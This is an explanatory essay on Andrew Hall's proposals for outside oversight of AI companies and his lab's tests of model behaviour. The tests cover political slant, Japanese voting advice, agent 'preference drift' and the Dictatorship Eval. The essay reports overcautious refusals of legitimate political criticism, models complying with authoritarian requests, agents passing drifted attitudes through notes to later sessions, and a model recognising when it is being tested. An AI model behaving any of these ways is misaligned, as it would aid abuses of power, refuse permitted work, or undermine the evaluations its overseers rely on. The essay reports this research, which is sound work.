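Hall calls enforcement the hardest question, and his plan doesn't fully answer it. In his English example, the Crown kept its word because Parliament controlled its money. Under his plan, the board wouldn't control Anthropic's money. He says the enforcer could be an independent trust or an insurer with audit rights, and points to Meta's Oversight Board as a working example. But Meta can decline to pay for that Board after 2028, and has already told it which questions not to consider. Anthropic could secure a board's funding by endowing it permanently at the start, but the board would also need a contract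 that let it choose its own subjects.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) still argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should learn from the Board. They call for independent, representative overseers who apply standards from outside the company, a proposal that Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Board, so they are hardly neutral about its value.

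Joshua Achiam, who has worked at OpenAI, has nearly the opposite worry about Claude's constitution. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* (2026) quotes him as saying that seemingly harmless choices in the document might give Claude "a huge amount of authority" over whom to grant power to. Hall's board would oversee the company, but if Achiam is right, someone also needs to examine how much judgement the company has left to the model.

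### The case for ordinary law

Hall compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where democracies don't let companies set their own safety standards. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from the first half of 2026, he agrees that AI constitutions "shouldn't strictly be necessary", because elected governments ought to do the job. But he expects governments to take too long, so he wants companies to bind themselves.

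Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares that concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened government to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He has favoured starting with laws that require companies to be open about their safety work. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this gradual approach is too slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei believes.

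In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for legal controls on how companies develop and test models. They cite experiments with unreleased models in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Hall's first step has a gap here, because a board that can only delay releases could not have stopped the attacks, although one with full access to safety tests might have seen the danger and warned people.

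An AI company can't rewrite a law, a safeguard Hall finds missing from Claude's constitution. But giving a regulator power over AI companies also gives the government more control of the technology, and Hall lists a dictatorial government as one of three dangers. That is a reason to add an outside board, but not to do without a regulator.

Beneath both essays, Hall disclosed consulting income from companies he advised, including Meta, which bears on some of his arguments. He ends the January essay with a challenge to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "every company racing toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He doesn't name Meta, which competes with them, and mentions its oversight only as a good example. Readers don't have to trust him to accept his main criticism of Anthropic, since anyone can see who has the power to amend its constitution. His use of Meta's oversight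 as a model is more open to question. He also wrote that his estimate of catastrophic risk was probably lower than that of most of the constitution's writers, and that his proposals "reflect their anxieties, not mine".

### What might move the companies

Hall doesn't expect companies to give up power out of goodwill. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he names three things that could persuade them. They might do it to head off harsher rules, but only if they believe the government would follow through. They might do it to gain an edge over competitors, but only if customers and investors reward restraint. Or the public might demand it, but people would have to organize, not just express concern to pollsters. He thinks none of these is strong enough alone.

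Hall examined public pressure more closely in May 2026 in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, about an economy that grows quickly while AI puts people out of work. He expects that the unemployed would be furious to see investors and business owners get rich, whereas in a normal recession most people suffer together.

He argued that this backlash had not yet begun. Americans disliked AI, but in a Fox News poll that April at most 1% named it the country's most important issue, and bills in state legislatures were modest. In later research, cited in Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, he found that only 0.7% of Democrats' fundraising emails were substantively about AI.

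Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise could have reversed the 2024 result. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary and that the estimates come from periods when jobs and growth mostly fell together. It is also hard to measure whether people clearly blame AI, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Economists in a survey he cites expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, so unemployment may never rise enough to meet his threshold.

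To prevent such anger, OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has raised the idea of taxing computing power. Hall thinks these offers will fail because lasting social contracts come from bargaining between groups with real power, and the workers who would lose their jobs have not organized yet. He would rather the companies published data on how people use AI and which jobs it displaces, so that those workers can negotiate with good information.

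Public concern grew in the autumn of 2026, apparently more because of safety incidents than unemployment. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from that year. Depending on the wording, between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or companies should slow down or stop. Democrats had begun to attack the Trump administration over its resistance to regulation. Hall might still call this anxiety, since he reserves "backlash" for concrete demands to punish the industry. But his forecast left out the possibility that a frightening accident would make AI a campaign issue before job losses did.

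### A pause in AI development

Hall has been dismissive of calls to halt AI development. In January he described a global pause as something "the industry knows will never happen", and in *Building Political Superintelligence* he wrote, "I'm not interested in slowing AI down." He would rather speed up the building of institutions to control it. His own plan is in some tension with this, because a 90-day delay is long for companies that release new models every few months. He answers that good rules might even speed up the work, by reassuring researchers that they aren't helping to build a dictatorship.

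He wrote this before the industry's leaders themselves began asking for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026, the heads of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that it was time to moderate frontier development (Palfrey, 2026, *Holding up more voices in this big week*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the United Nations Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

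President Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". Hall was right to doubt that governments would agree to a pause, and the refusal also supports his view that the threat of regulation is weak. But he had treated slowing down as an idea for protesters, and within months the companies' leaders were calling for a milder version of it.

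Their statements come close to the conditional promise Hall had recommended to Anthropic. In January he noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would reconsider the pace of development if he knew his peers felt the same. By September several of those peers had said they did. Palfrey cautioned that these were only words from companies with a long record of rushing ahead. Arms control agreements usually include inspections, and Hall's version would need an outside body to check whether each company had slowed down.

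## Tests of AI models and agents

Hall examines who controls AI models in his essays about AI companies, and his lab tests how models behave. He explained the purpose of these tests in *Building Political Superintelligence*. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see political reality more clearly, weigh trade-offs and contest power. He doesn't mean a system that settles politics for people, since many disputes come from conflicting values that intelligence can't remove.

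Hall compares AI with the printing press. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and political thinker, traced the Enlightenment and modern democracy to printed books. Hall thinks AI could go further, because it can analyse information for people as well as deliver it. But he is cautious because the press brought war and propaganda as well as learning, and societies took about two centuries to work through the disruption. He is also cautious because a few companies run the most powerful AI models and can alter them remotely, whereas many places eventually had their own presses.

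The programme has three layers. On information, AI should make voters and governments better informed. On representation, AI agents should act faithfully for people too busy to follow politics. On governance, people need rules that stop AI companies from using the technology to dominate them.

Hall's evidence that better information improves government predates AI. He cites a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where the press covered politicians more intensively, legislators worked harder and voters knew more about the candidates. His lab's own tests have mostly found shortcomings in current AI models.

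### Political slant

In 2025 Hall and the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to rate the political slant of AI models' answers. Hall says the lab's work on bias shows that models favour some views over others on contested issues, although Americans say they prefer less slanted answers. He told Herhalt that four papers at a conference he chaired all found the models' values to be somewhat left of centre.

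Such ratings measure readers' perception of an answer, not its accuracy. Readers' judgement is a sensible measure on questions of values, such as whether abortion should be legal, because they have no correct answer, but it can mislead on questions of fact. A model that accurately reported Hall's own finding on vote-by-mail might look slanted to someone who is sure that mail ballots decide elections, while a vaguer answer might look fairer but be less informative. Training a model only to satisfy raters from both parties could therefore make it less accurate.

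Anthropic used a different kind of measure in the tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. It found that the model was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. It also found that answers to contested questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. A survey of Americans would probably miss this form of slant.

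Hall said he was not overly alarmed by the slant in current models. He worries more about what happens if most work comes to depend on a few of them. Whoever ran a company that makes one of those models could then impose their values on what people can write or learn, by choice or under government pressure.

### Voting advice in Japan

A model can also mislead voters through the sources it reads. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from three companies during Japan's 2026 Lower House election and asked which party each voter should support. They later ran a follow-up with four frontier models.

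The models' recommendations depended mainly on policy views, as a voter would want. Changing a profile's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for changing its demographic details. But when the views leaned left, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although Japan has other left-leaning parties.

Hall's explanation is that the models rely on the sources they can access. He told Gilson that all the major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from their content. But the Communist Party's daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is free for anyone to read. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that the party's website was among the most cited sources across all the models. When the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations, the models always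 labelled the big newspapers and television networks correctly but often classed the party's site as independent journalism.

The citations fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a model that recommended the Communists for another reason might also cite their website. Hall and Miyazaki make the claim more cautiously in the paper than Hall did in his interview. According to Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre, they wrote that the sources a model can retrieve "may" shape its advice as much as its training does.

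The advice was also not obviously wrong, since the Communist Party may well have been the closest match for some of the invented voters. The agreement between models is suspicious mainly because it covered such a broad range of left-leaning voters, and because the models often treated a party's newspaper as independent reporting. Hall wants new ways to pay news outlets for giving AI access to their work. The few existing deals mostly involve American publishers, so the problem is probably worse in other countries.

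### Agents that act for voters

Hall told Gilson that a small and fairly extreme minority often captures school boards, city councils and primary elections because few other people have time to take part. He would like each citizen to have an AI agent that shares their values and follows politics for them. It could watch council meetings, comment on proposed regulations or suggest how to vote. This might solve the problem of low participation he had seen at Facebook and in crypto, but only if the agent kept to its owner's views without supervision.

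His lab tested this in an experiment on overwork. AI models learn partly from online forums such as Reddit, where people complain about their jobs and about capitalism. The researchers suspected that dull, unrewarded work might lead an agent to draw on that material. They made some agents repeat tedious, thankless tasks, while others got more praise and better feedback and did not have to repeat their tasks.

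The overworked agents more often took on the persona of a forum user hostile to American capitalism. Hall told Gilson that the treatment moved their attitudes "quite a bit", though he gave no figure. The researchers also had the agents write notes for later agents, and the notes passed on the Marxist attitudes. This may matter more than the first result, because an agent on a long job often relies on notes from earlier sessions and might keep their opinions even when its owner starts a new session.

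Hall doesn't think the agents were conscious or rebelling. He calls the change "preference drift", a shift in the persona a model adopts as it works. He said the lab had not yet tested whether the drift affects behaviour. For example, an agent that summarises the news might voice Marxist opinions when asked and still write the same summaries as before.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 give some reason to take the attitudes seriously. The company found that the model's actions matched its stated views more closely than in earlier Claude models, so a change in its views might be more likely to show up in its work. But Opus 4.8 also behaved more consistently when testers varied the prompts for the same situation, so its views might drift less in the first place. Neither finding comes from a test of overwork.

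Hall found another weakness when he used AI to recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. The recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them. For a political agent this could be worse than drift, because the people who write proposals have a motive to find wording that produces the recommendation they want. JPMorgan is already building an AI system to vote on behalf of $7 trillion in client assets.

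Even a steady agent would run on a model that a company controls. Hall asks what would happen if a voter told an agent to file a complaint against the company that built its model. He suggests something like a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put a client's interests first, backed by technology that would expose any violation.

### The Dictatorship Eval

In one experiment on the governance layer, Hall gave a group of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance. His best-known test is about people who might use AI to gain power over others.

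*The Dictatorship Eval* measured whether AI models resist authoritarian requests. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. In some, a government wants help with mass surveillance or disinformation. In others, a company wants to target its critics or hide a model's safety problems from inspectors. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, and at the lowest level the user stated directly what they wanted. He ran all the scenarios on five models in March 2026.

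Hall had AI models score the answers on a scale up to 5, rotating the judges so that no model graded itself, and counted a score of 4 or more as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Resistance generally fell as the purpose became less explicit, and at the hardest level all five models complied with almost every request.

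Hall had not yet checked the judges against human raters but planned to do so before submitting a paper for peer review. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Claude and DeepSeek on direct requests, but they could change the order of models with similar scores.

The test also can't measure how much power a company's own leaders have over its model, since they can retrain it. *AuAu* (2026), a later study of authoritarian attitudes in 17 models, gives a sense of how much the test misses. When an operator's standing instructions were authoritarian, the models' authoritarian tendencies grew massively, and only two models were robust. Hall ran his March test without such instructions.

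### How Anthropic used the test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. That week, Hall announced in the Free Systems newsletter that the company was "directly using" his test to train and evaluate its models. The Hoover Institution has since made the same claim.

The system card supports a narrower claim. Anthropic has one AI model probe another in about 1,300 simulated scenarios, while a judge model scores the behaviour on several dozen measures. One of these, "Undermining liberal democracy", covers willingly helping with coups, election tampering, and politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation. In a footnote, Anthropic credits Hall's test as the inspiration. This is good evidence that he influenced how Anthropic evaluates its models, but not that Anthropic ran his test itself or used it in training. Hall may have known more than Anthropic disclosed in the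 card, since he had thanked "a whole group of folks at Anthropic" for comments on his work.

Anthropic's measure is also hard to compare with Hall's because the company averages each score over all of its roughly 2,600 investigations, many of which have nothing to do with politics. The average can therefore be low even if the model behaves poorly in the few cases where someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 could readily tell most of the simulated sessions from real use. The model's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, but a model that recognises a test may still behave better than it would otherwise.

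If Anthropic did train on Hall's scenarios, good scores on them would prove less, just as students who have seen an exam may do well without knowing the subject. Hall had posted the whole test online in March so that other researchers could build on it. After Anthropic adopted it, he wrote that future scenarios would have to stay secret. He also wrote that he wanted Google, OpenAI and others to use the test.

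### Results for twenty models

By July 2026 the test had nine levels of difficulty and 103 scenarios kept back so that models could not train on them. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reproduced scores for 20 models from the public leaderboard on 20 July. The article is a polemic, and its breakdown by difficulty contradicts its overall scores, so the overall scores are safer to use. The table compares the companies from the March test. The July percentages cover all nine levels, so they are not comparable with the March results for direct requests.

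| Company | Model tested in March | Direct requests resisted in March | Same model's overall score in July | Company's highest score in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 83.5% | 91.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | All | 75.7% | 85.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most | 53.4% | 53.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Half | Not listed | 66% (Grok 4.5) |
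| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | About a fifth | 1% | 11.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

Hall wrote in May that Opus 4.8 had "continued to improve on the eval", referring to Anthropic's measure. On his own test in July, Opus 4.8 scored 86.4% and Opus 4.7 scored 88.3%. They differed by only two scenarios out of 103, so the two models were about equal.

A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its score. Among Chinese models, Kimi K3 scored 90.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tied for first place, while its Llama 4 Maverick came last and resisted nothing. *AuAu* likewise found that origin did not predict the strength of models' authoritarian tendencies, which were substantial in models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China.

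Live in the Future argues that high scores make a model less useful, because a model that resists 91% of requests is refusing to do its job. But that figure applies only to requests that Hall wrote to be authoritarian. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.7, although the two did about equally well on Hall's test. It is still fair to object that the score does not count mistaken refusals, since a model that refused everything would get 100%.

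### Whether models should refuse

Hall published the test shortly after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Dario Amodei had ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hall called the dispute the easy case because everyone could see what the government was asking for. He expects most authoritarian requests to look like routine administration.

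He made the best case he could for each side. The argument for refusal is that models do more and more of people's work, so without the right values they will become tools for bad actors and might later become dangerous themselves. The argument against is that humans should decide how to use a technology, however powerful it is. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary public office or a censor, and the model often can't distinguish the two. A model that refused anything someone could misuse would be useless for most legitimate institutional work. Refusal would also let private companies overrule an elected government.

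Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He wants developers to make models better at recognising what they are helping to build, and wants laws, regulators and contracts to determine what a model should do with that knowledge. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves open what a model should do until those rules exist. For now, the company chooses the model's default behaviour, which is what worries opponents of refusal.

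### Refusing to criticise governments

Refusals can also protect those in power. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models for its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), asking them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about the five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about the five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

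The researchers sent every request in English from an address in Australia, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user. Some refusals cited those laws anyway. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand on the grounds that it could not break the country's laws against insulting the monarchy. Other models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about President Trump.

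The Oversight Board could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Restrictive laws are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, where speech is free, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places tested. Models may avoid subjects that look politically risky. The Board's measurements are more reliable than Hall's in March, because human reviewers checked a sample of 390 responses and agreed with the automatic labels 97% of the time. However, the Board tested only two kinds of critical material and ten places.

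Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both tests. It resisted none of Hall's July scenarios, yet it refused 30% of the requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive group and none in the free group. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% in the restrictive group and 16% in the free group. It is older than any Claude model in Hall's results, so this doesn't show whether the Claude models that are good at resisting authoritarian requests also refuse to help dissidents. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, at 24% and 23%, and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group.

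A model that refused every political request would score well on Hall's test, and one that wrote whatever criticism a user wanted would score well on the Board's. Training models to do well on only one test could easily make them do worse on the other. *PowerBench* (2026), an academic test from October, partly fills the gap between them by measuring how much a model helps someone who wants to shift power, and whether this depends on the person's nationality, the language they use and whom the request would affect.
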